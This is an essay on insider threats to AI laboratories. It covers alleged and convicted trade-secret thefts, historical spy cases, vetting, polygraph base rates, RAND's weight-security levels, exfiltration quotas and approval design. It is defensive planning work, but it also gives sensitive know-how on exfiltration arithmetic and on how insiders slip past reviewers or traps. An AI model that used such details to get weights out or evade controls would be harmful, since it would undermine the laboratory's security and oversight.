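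On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to put Alfozan back in custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December and that he would remain free on bond until then. The request included new allegations that investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). They had also found transcripts that he had allegedly sorted by date and content. If so, the recording probably began well before 28 September, since dozens of meetings are a lot for two days. Alfozan's lawyer says his client has complied with the terms of his release and won't flee.

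Nothing in the published allegations suggests that a belief shared with colleagues played a part. If the prosecutors' account is accurate, a job offer and a tie to a foreign country would explain more, although prosecutors don't accuse him of spying in the complaint and no one has alleged that a government directed him. The allegations also don't cover who recommended him to OpenAI or vouched for him, so we can't tell from them whether misplaced trust helped him.

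### A conviction at Google

The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, has gone further, to a conviction for economic espionage. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models in its data centres. They could help a competitor build the machines that produce model weights, but they were not weights themselves.

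Around June 2022, while he was uploading the files, Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was still uploading files while founding his own company in China and acting as its chief executive. He pitched investors on building an AI supercomputer based on Google's designs, with some changes. He was still a Google employee in December 2023, about 19 months after the uploads began, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. He resigned less than two weeks later.

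In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which here meant stealing them to benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August a federal judge acquitted him on the espionage counts and upheld the theft convictions. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and held that the evidence didn't prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government.

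Ding is appealing against what remains of his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The US State Department nevertheless imposed sanctions on his business network in October. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Money and career explain this case better than any belief he shared with colleagues. He wanted to run an AI company, and he took the designs that would have made his pitch to investors credible. He also applied to a Shanghai programme that recruits skilled people, writing that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing power. He might have believed this, or just written what an applicant to such a programme would write. Either way, it wasn't why his colleagues at Google trusted him. The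 published account describes him moving files to a private account for almost a year, which better monitoring of file transfers might have caught whether or not his colleagues liked him.

### xAI's lawsuits

Employers also file their own lawsuits, and these cases are harder to count. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a departing engineer, accusing him of taking trade secrets on his way to a job at OpenAI. A complaint gives only the employer's side and can't by itself prove theft. If the accusation is true, the likely motive is again career rather than shared belief, since he was changing employers.

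xAI also sued OpenAI, in a separate case that shows why accusations are a poor substitute for findings. A federal court in California dismissed that suit in February 2026 but gave xAI three weeks to amend it. xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for more support for its claims. Judge Rita Lin refused, holding that it should have investigated the facts before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had accused xAI of trying to "bully" former employees. The dismissal doesn't prove that nobody took secrets from xAI. But AI companies compete fiercely for staff, and a company could sue partly to discourage others from leaving.

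### The public record on stolen weights

None of these cases involves a confirmed theft of model weights. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert survey of the evidence, stated that nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025. Of the cases that have made news since, the OpenAI case concerns recorded conversations, and the files in Ding's case described hardware and software.

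The statement presumably leaves out leaks of models that companies had already shared. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral said that an early customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's older models. These leaks did much less harm than the theft of a secret frontier model would. But they show that people with authorised access sometimes pass weights on, and that such people may work outside the company that developed the model.

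### Why so few cases leave the rate uncertain

The lack of confirmed weight thefts is weak evidence that the rate is close to zero if few thefts become public. Suppose AI companies have so far given people a total of 5,000 person-years of access to secret weights, for example 1,000 people for five years each. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent a year, there would have been about five thefts. If each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, the chance that all five stayed secret would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If each had a nine in ten chance of becoming public, the chance that all five stayed secret would be 1 in 100,000.

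The same figures give an upper limit on the risk. If every theft became public, a clean record over 5,000 person-years would let a board rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate above about 0.06 per cent per person per year. If only one theft in ten became public, that limit would rise to about 0.6 per cent. For a laboratory where 30 people can reach the weights, the yearly risk would be at most 2 per cent in the first case and at most 16 or 17 per cent in the second. Nobody has measured what share of thefts becomes public, and the figure of 5,000 person-years is a guess.

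There are good reasons to think the share could be low. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A government that obtained a competitor's weights would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and a company that discovered a theft might prefer to deal with it privately. Ding's uploads began almost two years before his indictment in March 2024. OpenAI allegedly missed a series of recordings until its staff happened to find a device behind a television. A small safety organisation with no security team would probably have missed both the uploads and the recordings. But most attempts may fail, or hardly anyone may try, and either would produce much the same public record.

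Even counting the known cases takes judgement. A list of insider trade-secret thefts at American AI companies could include only Ding, whose conviction is under appeal. Adding the untried charge against Alfozan and xAI's accusation against its engineer would triple the estimated rate. A list of AI espionage convictions would have included Ding in February 2026 but not that September.

The cases are also a biased sample of motives. The FBI and the Justice Department look especially hard for foreign involvement, so thefts with a foreign tie are probably more likely to reach court than thefts by someone starting a domestic business. The fraud studies had the same problem, since the SEC appeared to find more fraud where it had offices. Two prosecutions of people with ties abroad are therefore no reason to judge a colleague's honesty by nationality.

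Cases driven by shared belief could be missing from this record for a similar reason. People who bend a test result for the cause may not have committed a crime, and their colleagues may not complain. FTX is the only one of these cases in which belonging to the community clearly helped a deceiver, who was a donor rather than a laboratory employee. A board planning against the theft of secrets has more reason to focus on money, careers and foreign pressure than on shared belief. Shared belief may matter more to how long a betrayal lasts before anyone investigates, but these cases provide no evidence on that.

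### Attaching a loss

A board doesn't need to know the exact rate of betrayal, because many decisions would be the same across a wide range of rates. Suppose that losing the weights would cost the laboratory $1 billion, and that cutting access from 300 people to 30 would cost $5 million a year in slower research. At a rate of 0.1 per cent per person a year, the cut lowers the yearly chance of a betrayal from 26 per cent to 3 per cent, which reduces the expected loss by about $230 million a year. At 0.01 per cent, it reduces the expected loss by about $27 million a year. The cut would cost more than it saved only if the rate were below roughly 0.002 per cent, or 1 person in 50,000 a year.

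That calculation assumes every betrayal succeeds. If only one attempt in ten got the weights out, the saving at the lowest rate in the table would fall to about $2.7 million, which is less than the cost of cutting access. A laboratory with strong technical defences and slow, delicate research might then reasonably leave more people with access. The $1 billion also covers only the laboratory's own loss. Harm to outsiders from a stolen model could be much larger, but it is so hard to estimate that the board should probably record it separately rather than include a guess in the total.

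The other assets need their own rates and losses. Five people can approve payments, and a yearly rate of 0.1 per cent each gives about a 0.5 per cent chance of theft in any year. If a thief could take $5 million, the expected loss is $25,000 a year, so an expensive new control on payments would need further justification. The risk from the dozen people who could alter a safety result is harder to estimate. Their rate is probably higher, because people can excuse rounding a number in a favourable direction much more easily than stealing a model. Most of the loss would fall on people who relied on the result.

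If such a list already has 30 people on it, adding the researcher who wants the model without its safety filters raises the yearly chance of a betrayal from 2.96 per cent to 3.05 per cent at the illustrative rate. Refusing her alone would reduce the risk very little, and the board might lose some useful safety research. But a laboratory's list grows from 30 people to 300 through 270 approvals of requests that each looked this harmless. The board would do better to limit the size of the whole list and, when it adds her, to ask who no longer needs access.

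## Vetting people who come recommended

A board that has limited how many people can access its newest model still has to choose them, and in a close-knit laboratory nearly every candidate comes warmly recommended. Proper vetting takes four steps. The laboratory first verifies the person's identity and history, because even a strong reference is useless if the applicant is using someone else's name. It then traces each reference back to something the referee saw. It checks more deeply where the access is more dangerous, and it checks again when the person's access, finances or loyalties change.

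### "Not in my organisation"

Managers often skip these steps because they think their own staff don't need them. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from intelligence agencies, armies, banks and other organisations as lessons for people who guard nuclear sites. It begins by warning against assuming that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere. Casinos and diamond mines expect some employees to steal, and plan for it. Organisations that regard their staff as a carefully screened elite tend to praise everyone's loyalty, partly to keep up morale, and their managers can come to believe the praise.

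AI safety organisations seem at least as likely to make this mistake, since several were founded on the belief that other people weren't careful enough. Bunn and Sagan also warn of a halo effect, in which managers assume that employees they like are trustworthy.

According to the guide, it is equally wrong to believe that a background check settles the matter. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, was a trusted employee who had worked there for many years. Like any collection of fraud cases, the guide can't show how often popular employees betray anyone, but it is a useful record of how checks go wrong.

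### Verifying identity and history

A laboratory can catch applicants who aren't who they say they are by examining their passports in person, confirming degrees with the university, and confirming past jobs by phoning employers on numbers it found itself. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people seeking jobs under false identities have targeted it and that it expects more of them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field based on interviews with more than 20 experts, describes how North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get computing jobs at American companies.

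The check takes a few hours and costs a small fee. It is nearly useless against a person whose identity and history are genuine. If it does find something important, someone still has to interpret it.

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. In 1934 the German consulate in Bristol told the local police that he was a communist, and the report reached MI5, Britain's domestic security service. MI5 gave it little weight because it came from the Nazi government. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany, recruited Fuchs to Britain's atomic bomb project and took him in as a lodger. Fuchs began passing secrets to the Soviet Union that year. When Britain sent him to join the American bomb project, officials there accepted British assurances that he was reliable.

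Fuchs shared his colleagues' aim of building the bomb before Hitler did, and he worked hard for it. They mistakenly treated his sincere hatred of the Nazis as evidence of his loyalty to Britain. He spied out of belief and took almost no money, so investigators would have found nothing in his bank account. He confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers read Soviet messages that pointed to him.

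MI5 can't fairly be blamed for not simply barring Fuchs, since many refugees from Hitler had been communists and most of them never spied. But it had a specific reason to ask him about his politics and to look again each time he moved to more secret work. It did review him more than once and found nothing it thought conclusive.

### Tracing references to something the referee saw

Kim Philby joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, in 1940, six years after Soviet intelligence had recruited him. He came from the right sort of family and had been to Westminster School and Cambridge. Valentine Vivian, a senior MI6 officer, later recalled that when he was asked about Philby, he said he knew the family. He did, but that was no evidence of what Philby himself had been doing. A few questions to people who had known Philby in Vienna might have revealed that in 1934 he helped the communist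 underground there and married an Austrian communist.

By the end of the Second World War Philby was running MI6's work against the Soviet Union. He came under suspicion in 1951, when two of his friends in the Foreign Office fled to Moscow, and he had to resign. MI5's investigators thought he was probably a Soviet spy, but many of his MI6 colleagues thought a man like him couldn't be one. In 1956 MI6 began using him again, as an agent in Beirut. He fled to Moscow in 1963.

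To avoid Vivian's mistake, a laboratory can phone each referee and ask how they know the applicant, what they have seen her do when honesty was against her interests, and which of their opinions came from other people. If a referee says that everyone knows she is reliable, the caller asks who told him and phones that person next, continuing until they reach someone with first-hand knowledge or can trace the claim no further. Endorsements that trace back to the same person count as one. Speaking to former colleagues whom the applicant didn't suggest also helps.

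Phone calls can uncover what written references leave out. Before the US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, he had defended suicide bombing to his peers and supervisors for years and performed very badly at his job, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Bunn and Sagan explain that removing him would have taken a lot of work, and that his colleagues knew he would soon move to another base. The Army called officers "packaged for export" when their superiors praised them to get rid of them. A laboratory director who wants a difficult researcher to leave quietly has the same temptation to write a good reference.

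Tracing references might take a senior person a day for each applicant. Former employers who fear a lawsuit may confirm only dates and job titles. Newcomers will also have fewer people to speak for them than community members do, and the laboratory should treat that as missing information, not as a bad sign.

The method can't reveal what nobody saw. Philby's friends in MI6 had plenty of first-hand experience of him and found him able, funny and good company, but they had never been in a position to see whether he was loyal.

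### Matching the depth of checking to the access

Checking everyone deeply would be expensive and intrusive. An intern who works only with public models may need only an identity check. Someone who can copy model weights warrants questions about debts, outside business interests and contact with foreign governments, as well as conversations with former colleagues. The United States also bases checks on access when it regulates dangerous pathogens. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that anyone with access to a listed pathogen must submit a form and fingerprints for the FBI to review.

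Bruce Ivins had such access as a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that he alone mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people and made 17 others ill in 2001. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the evidence.

A panel of experts later reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records with a judge's approval. It found that most of his colleagues knew him as an esteemed, awkward and harmless scientist who juggled at parties and played the keyboard at church, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). He had also stalked women and broken into sorority houses. The panel thought his psychiatric history should have kept him from getting the security clearance he needed to start work in 1980. *2001 Anthrax Attacks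 Were Preventable* (Ryan, 2011) quotes its finding that the information was "readily available in the medical record" if anyone had pursued it. Ivins had left his illness off his medical forms, and officials didn't follow up on his behaviour (The Washington Times, 2011).

This account calls for some caution, because some of Ivins's colleagues still believe he was innocent. The panel's chairman was also a longtime FBI consultant, and its members already knew the outcome, which makes old warning signs look clearer than they were. ProPublica's *Secret Reports* describes security reviews suggesting that more people could have reached Fort Detrick's anthrax than investigators assumed. Those reviews found that new staff had worked with deadly germs before their background checks were complete. The easiest rule for an AI laboratory to adopt is therefore that nobody, not even a friend of the founders,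 gets sensitive access until their check is finished, which delays that access by a few weeks.

If Ivins did send the letters, his motive matters to people who work on neglected dangers. Bunn and Sagan believe he mainly wanted to renew national interest in anthrax and probably didn't mean to kill anyone. The panel put more weight on revenge, though it also thought he wanted to rescue his vaccine research. Bunn and Sagan also mention Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into a nuclear plant's control system to show that the plant needed better security. An AI researcher might similarly stage an incident to make the public take the risk seriously. Screening for loyalty to the mission would miss this person, who might well score highest.

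The Ivins case also shows that deep checks have drawbacks. If employers read psychiatric records, people who need treatment will have a reason to avoid it, and most people with a mental illness are no danger to anyone. A laboratory would do better to ask about conduct, such as threats, stalking or burglary, than about diagnoses.

### Checking again

According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turned against their organisations after joining them. Employees also accumulate access as they change roles. A check done at hiring is therefore out of date within a few years. The laboratory should repeat it when someone gains more sensitive access, falls into debt or becomes unexpectedly rich, starts a company, or begins talks with a competitor or a foreign government.

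Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began spying for the Soviet Union three years later. He continued, with long breaks, until his arrest in February 2001. He exposed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, and the Soviet authorities executed at least three of them. His colleagues knew him as a father of six who attended Mass every day and spoke fiercely against communism, which seemed inconsistent with spying for Moscow.

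The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found in *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) that in 25 years the FBI never gave Hanssen a lie-detector test or asked him to declare his finances, and repeated his background check only once, in 1996. That check was superficial. The Los Angeles Times (2003) noted that the main investigators didn't see his credit reports, and that he had deposited Soviet cash at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

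His rank and expertise helped him too. As a supervisor and a specialist in Soviet spying, he had broad access to the secrets he was selling and could search the FBI's files for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. Colleagues noticed that he was careless with secrets, and some quietly tried to keep sensitive material from him, but nobody noted this in his file. When technicians found password-breaking software on his computer, he said he had wanted to connect a colour printer, and nobody pursued it further.

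Meanwhile, the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA employee. CBS News' *FBI's Blind Eye Aided Spy* reports that the Inspector General criticised the bureau's "almost blind trust in its own agents", which is close to what Bunn and Sagan call "not in my organisation".

We can't know whether regular checks would have caught Hanssen, who didn't spend ostentatiously and understood how investigators worked. But a financial disclosure form would have forced him to declare the money or lie about it in writing. Nobody asked, so he told investigators nothing about it. A laboratory that reviews each of 30 people with access to the weights every two years would do 15 reviews a year. The bigger problem is that staff may resent having to explain their finances to an employer who claims to trust them, which is a good reason to start with the chief executive.

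Even perfect vetting would leave honest people open to threats. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast after seizing the families of two managers they needed to open the vault. Prosecutors charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

### Why a test for spies mostly flags loyal people

Some organisations hope to shorten vetting with a test that detects liars. The best-known is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical test of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes the polygraph is more accurate than the research supports. An examiner can catch more spies by lowering the threshold for flagging people, but this also flags more loyal staff.

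| | Flags people readily | Flags people reluctantly |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Spies missed | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Total flagged | 1,606 | 41 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a spy | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 20 |

On the sensitive setting, the test catches 80 per cent of the spies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the loyal employees. Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, testing 10,000 employees would flag 8 spies and about 1,600 loyal people. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were spies, the test would be no more accurate, but it would flag 800 spies and about 1,440 loyal people, so more than a third of those flagged would be spies.

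The reluctant setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly, but a laboratory that ran no test and declared everybody loyal would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Passing is also weak reassurance, because on this setting it lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250.

In a laboratory with 400 staff and one spy, the polygraph's sensitive setting would flag about 64 innocent people and have a one in five chance of missing the spy. The committee pointed out that doctors use imperfect screening tests too, but usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so a flagged employee can only undergo a long investigation. The committee thought no one should lose a job over the test result alone.

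The committee still thought polygraphs might deter some people from spying and frighten others into confessing, because people believe in them. This partly reconciles the committee's view with the Inspector General's complaint that the FBI never tested Hanssen. But passing can make a spy more trusted. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed his polygraph tests.

The same arithmetic applies to any trait that many loyal people share, such as debts, an unusual personality or relatives abroad. The problem is smaller for the vetting steps described above, because a false degree or an undeclared company is much rarer among honest applicants than a racing heart. A laboratory can also investigate and resolve such a finding, whereas nobody can verify what made a person nervous.

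### What laboratories do now

The largest AI companies have begun hiring people who used to catch spies. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported on 24 November 2026 that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic had hired from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told the newspaper that its vetting is strict and that it monitors insider risk, but outsiders can't see how strict the vetting is.

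Revelio Labs, which analyses job advertisements, counted 33 job openings at Anthropic for countering insider threats in 2026, up from 14 in 2025. At OpenAI the number rose from 9 to 22. The Chinese business site Huxiu published the figures in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article about Silicon Valley giants urgently recruiting experts to catch moles. The article also gives an earlier count of nine for Anthropic, but dates it to both 2023 and 2024. Either way, Anthropic had begun advertising more of these jobs before OpenAI found the recording device in its conference room.

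These are counts of advertisements, not hires, and a former Secret Service agent said both companies were struggling to fill the posts. OpenAI wants its senior investigators to have eight years' experience and a government security clearance, and offers a salary of up to $500,000. A small safety organisation can't compete for such people, but it could share an investigator with other organisations or pay an outside firm by the day.

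Outsiders have an advantage in vetting because they have few old friends in the AI safety community, but they need checking too. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Hanssen spied while working in counterintelligence. Investigators also have limited power over the people in charge. A recruiter of security staff told Huxiu that security teams have no veto and that executives do as they like.

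Gekker and colleagues go further and propose adapting government security clearances for AI companies. A clearance investigation covers a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media, and making a false statement can be a crime. The government could extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or offer companies parts of the process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, which private employers cannot do well themselves. People would need a higher level of approval for more sensitive systems, and investigators would regularly update each person's file.

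The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this idea tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of their ten most important priorities. Gekker and colleagues concede that heavy vetting can slow research and put off talented people. Hanssen, Ames and Ivins all held clearances, so the process doesn't guarantee loyalty, but it may still be useful, since nobody knows how many would-be spies it turned away or discouraged. The limited version looks more promising for a laboratory because it supplies the piece of information that friends and former employers are least likely to have.

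### Nationality

Clearances pose a problem because the United States generally grants them only to its own citizens, and many leading AI researchers are foreign. Some officials and commentators want tighter checks on foreign staff in any case. Their best argument is that a foreign government could put pressure on even an honest researcher who has family there. It can threaten an employee's parents if they live within its reach, and Chinese law requires citizens to assist the country's intelligence services.

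Critics reply that nationality predicts betrayal poorly. Philby was British, and Hanssen, Ames and Ivins were American. Britain interned Fuchs, a German, as an enemy alien in 1940 in case he helped Germany, but later gave him access to its atomic secrets, which he passed to the Soviet Union.

An invented example shows how much a check based on nationality could miss. Suppose a laboratory has 100 staff from a country that wants its secrets and 300 from elsewhere. Each of the 100 has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of working for that country's government, and each of the 300 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each of the 400 also has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of betraying the laboratory for money, a career or a cause. A thousand such laboratories would have about 530 betrayals a year, 330 of them by staff from elsewhere. Checking only the staff from that country would miss more than 60 per cent of the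 betrayals, and 998 of every 1,000 people checked would have done nothing wrong.

The example doesn't entirely favour the critics, because each of the 100 is still nearly twice as likely to betray the laboratory as each of the others. If the laboratory could run only 100 checks, it would find more traitors by checking those 100 than by checking 100 of the others. But it can instead check the 30 people who can copy the weights, whatever passports they hold.

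Suspicion based on origin has also done serious harm. Prosecutors accused Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, of stealing weapons designs for China. They never proved it, and the judge apologised for his treatment. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, after complaints that it cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese origin. Gekker and colleagues cite Linwei Ding's theft as committed for China's benefit, although his espionage convictions didn't stand.

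Fear of appearing to discriminate can lead to mistakes too. In 1984, after the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving the prime minister's Sikh bodyguards to the outside of her compound. Indira Gandhi refused because she thought it would cast doubt on her claim to be secular, and two of the guards killed her. Moving them might have saved her life, but it would have treated every loyal Sikh guard as a suspect. In Hasan's case, some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. But they had evidence about Hasan himself and could have acted on it without judging anyone else.

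Nationality can also make people too trusting. A manager may approve an applicant from his own country without proper checks because he knows her university and her accent, as Vivian did with Philby, and the Kenyan broker's clients suffered for a similar assumption. A laboratory can avoid both errors by asking everyone with the same access the same questions. Has any government or competitor offered you work or money? Could anyone put pressure on you through your family or your debts? Some foreign staff will have more to discuss, and the laboratory should follow up on their answers, first by offering help.

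## Limiting access to model weights and changes to models

Vetting will sometimes clear the wrong person, and an honest person can be threatened after passing every check. A laboratory therefore also has to limit what any one staff member can do alone. It must decide who may work with its model weights, what software they must use, who must approve the work, and what records to keep. It must make the same decisions about changes to a model, because an insider may do as much harm by altering a model as by stealing it.

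### Who may touch the weights

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels. Each level describes the attackers a laboratory could probably stop and includes all the controls from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of its rules about weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Log which account opened the weights, and when |
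| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Nobody can simply read or copy the files |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits how much data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Nobody enters the storage area unsupervised |

RAND's security levels for model weights first address insider threats at SL3. At SL2, the whole development team may have access to the weights, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks at that level. In 2024, RAND judged that no laboratory could yet reach SL5.

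The SL3 rules set a separate limit for each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, in a system that restricts how much data can leave. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. All access expires, so people who have changed jobs lose it unless they can justify renewing it. At the illustrative rate of betrayal used earlier, cutting the number of people who can copy the weights from 300 to 20 would lower the yearly chance of a betrayal among them from 26 to 2 per cent.

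The experts disagreed strongly about these numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. RAND argues that the number matters less if the software limits what those people can steal.

### Through what software

Most people who work with a model don't need the file that contains its weights. For example, the researcher who wants the newest model without its safety filters plans to type in questions and study the answers. She can do that while the weights stay on a server she can't read, so the board can approve her experiment without giving her a way to copy them.

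She could still misuse the unfiltered model, for example to plan a cyberattack, so the laboratory would have to log and review what she asks it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies tell regulators how many employees and contractors can use versions with reduced filters, separately from how many can access the weights.

RAND describes three ways to let people work with model weights without giving them a copy. The most restrictive allows only a short list of functions that the security team has approved, such as one that accepts text and returns text. Reviewers have to consider what a function could reveal if someone ran it millions of times, because one that looks harmless might eventually reveal the whole model. The second option lets researchers run any code but limits how much data they can take out. The third puts them in a room with an isolated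 network, where they can do anything with the weights but can't bring in or remove a storage device.

The second option depends on setting the right limit. RAND suggests that each researcher might receive one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. At that rate, one thief would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to steal a one-terabyte model. But a compressed or partial copy may still be useful, and RAND advises laboratories to assume that the valuable part is no more than a tenth the size of the full model. That cuts the time to about eight years for one person, or two months for all 50 working together.

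A laboratory should also limit the total amount of data that leaves the system. RAND gives the example of a limit below 1 per cent of the model's size per year, but the individual quotas it suggests would let staff exceed it. If 50 people each took a gigabyte a month, they would remove 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model in a year. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but even five friends could remove 6 per cent in that time.

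These restrictions affect safety research more than most other work. RAND notes that popular interpretability software gives users full access to the weights and so fails all three tests. Interpretability researchers would have to use the isolated room, rewrite their tools or study a less dangerous model.

Better hardware might eventually reduce this conflict. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip that runs only audited code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, though in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use. The experts consulted for Gekker and colleagues' agenda ranked it fourth among their top priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Several people who wrote the agenda work for a company that sells AI security services, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason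 for their view, since so many others share it.

### With whose approval

Some requests are too dangerous for one person to approve alone. At SL3, two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy of the full weights. Anthropic (2026) lists similar plans, first published in October 2024, on its page of safety policy updates. Staff would have to give a reason, use a physical security key and get another employee's approval before receiving temporary access to weights, with the fewest permissions possible.

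A second reviewer may add a lot of protection or none, depending on whether they judge requests independently of the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 per cent of bad requests. If they judge independently, only 4 per cent get through (0.2 × 0.2), because both reviewers have to miss the same request. If the second simply follows the first, 20 per cent get through, the same as with one reviewer, although the laboratory's records would still show two signatures.

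Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time and decides independently otherwise, 12 per cent of bad requests get through. Adding a third reviewer who also copies the first wouldn't lower that figure. If all three reviewed independently, less than 1 per cent would get through, compared with 4 per cent for two independent reviewers.

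The simplest way to keep the second judgement independent is to have each reviewer record a decision and a reason before seeing what the other decided. This takes almost no extra effort, and it works even between friends, provided they don't discuss the request beforehand.

The person making a request shouldn't choose who reviews it. Suppose a laboratory requires two reviewers to approve each request. It has ten reviewers, one of whom approves everything, and the others each independently miss 20 per cent of bad requests. Someone with a bad request who can choose one of the two reviewers will choose the one who approves everything, and the request will get through 20 per cent of the time. If software picks both reviewers at random, the pair will include that reviewer a fifth of the time, and about 7 per cent of bad requests will get through.

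Friends and subordinates make poor approvers. A friend may not look closely because he already believes the request is honest, and a subordinate may see a problem but approve the request anyway because refusing could harm her career. The laboratory can ask approvers to declare close friends, partners, housemates and anyone who influences their pay or promotion, and program the rota not to assign them each other's requests. Where there are two reviewers, neither should report to the other, because the junior one would have a reason to agree.

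Everyone else in the company is the chief executive's subordinate, so a board member or an outside security firm could review the chief executive's requests. A director whom the chief executive appointed would be a weak choice, given the earlier evidence on corporate fraud. In a safety organisation with 15 staff, it is hard to find an independent reviewer for anyone's requests, because all the staff are friends. The organisation could exchange reviewers with another, although in a field this small those reviewers may also be friends of the staff.

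The laboratory also needs to check whether its reviewers catch 80 per cent of bad requests, which it can do by having the security team submit some fake ones. If a reviewer approves them all, the laboratory can learn this before a theft occurs. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when.

### With what record

Approval covers only what people say they intend to do, so the laboratory also needs a record of what they did, in logs they can't alter. From SL2 upwards, RAND asks for logs that accept new entries but no edits, and at SL4 the hardware has to prevent editing. People who work with the weights shouldn't also maintain the logs, because a thief among them could delete the evidence.

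Someone also has to read the logs, since even a perfect record of Linwei Ding's uploads wouldn't have protected Google if nobody had looked at it. At SL3 the security team checks a sample of activity by hand, while software flags anomalies such as a sudden rise in the amount of data leaving the system. RAND also wants staff to know about the monitoring, since knowing may deter someone who is tempted.

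An organisation can also leave a fake copy of the weights where nobody has a reason to look, with an alarm that sounds if anyone opens it. Anthropic included fake weights in its 2024 plans. Many of RAND's experts thought such traps were ineffective, and a careful insider might avoid them. But they produce few of the false alarms that make the polygraph so unhelpful.

### What laboratories promise about insiders

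In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 under protections called ASL-3, which included a security standard meant to protect the model's weights from most attackers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, required these protections for models above certain levels of capability. Anthropic said it was applying them as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed them.

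On 14 May, about a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed that standard in a revision it called minor. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled staff working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders".

One AI safety researcher objected that the change might not be minor. Anthropic counted employees as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process model weights, and outsiders could not tell whether that meant a handful of people or most of the technical staff. The critic added that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a laboratory that is open to theft by its staff may also be open to theft by outsiders. The critic suspected from the timing that Anthropic had failed to meet its original standard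 and had lowered it, but also described ways the company might have complied throughout.

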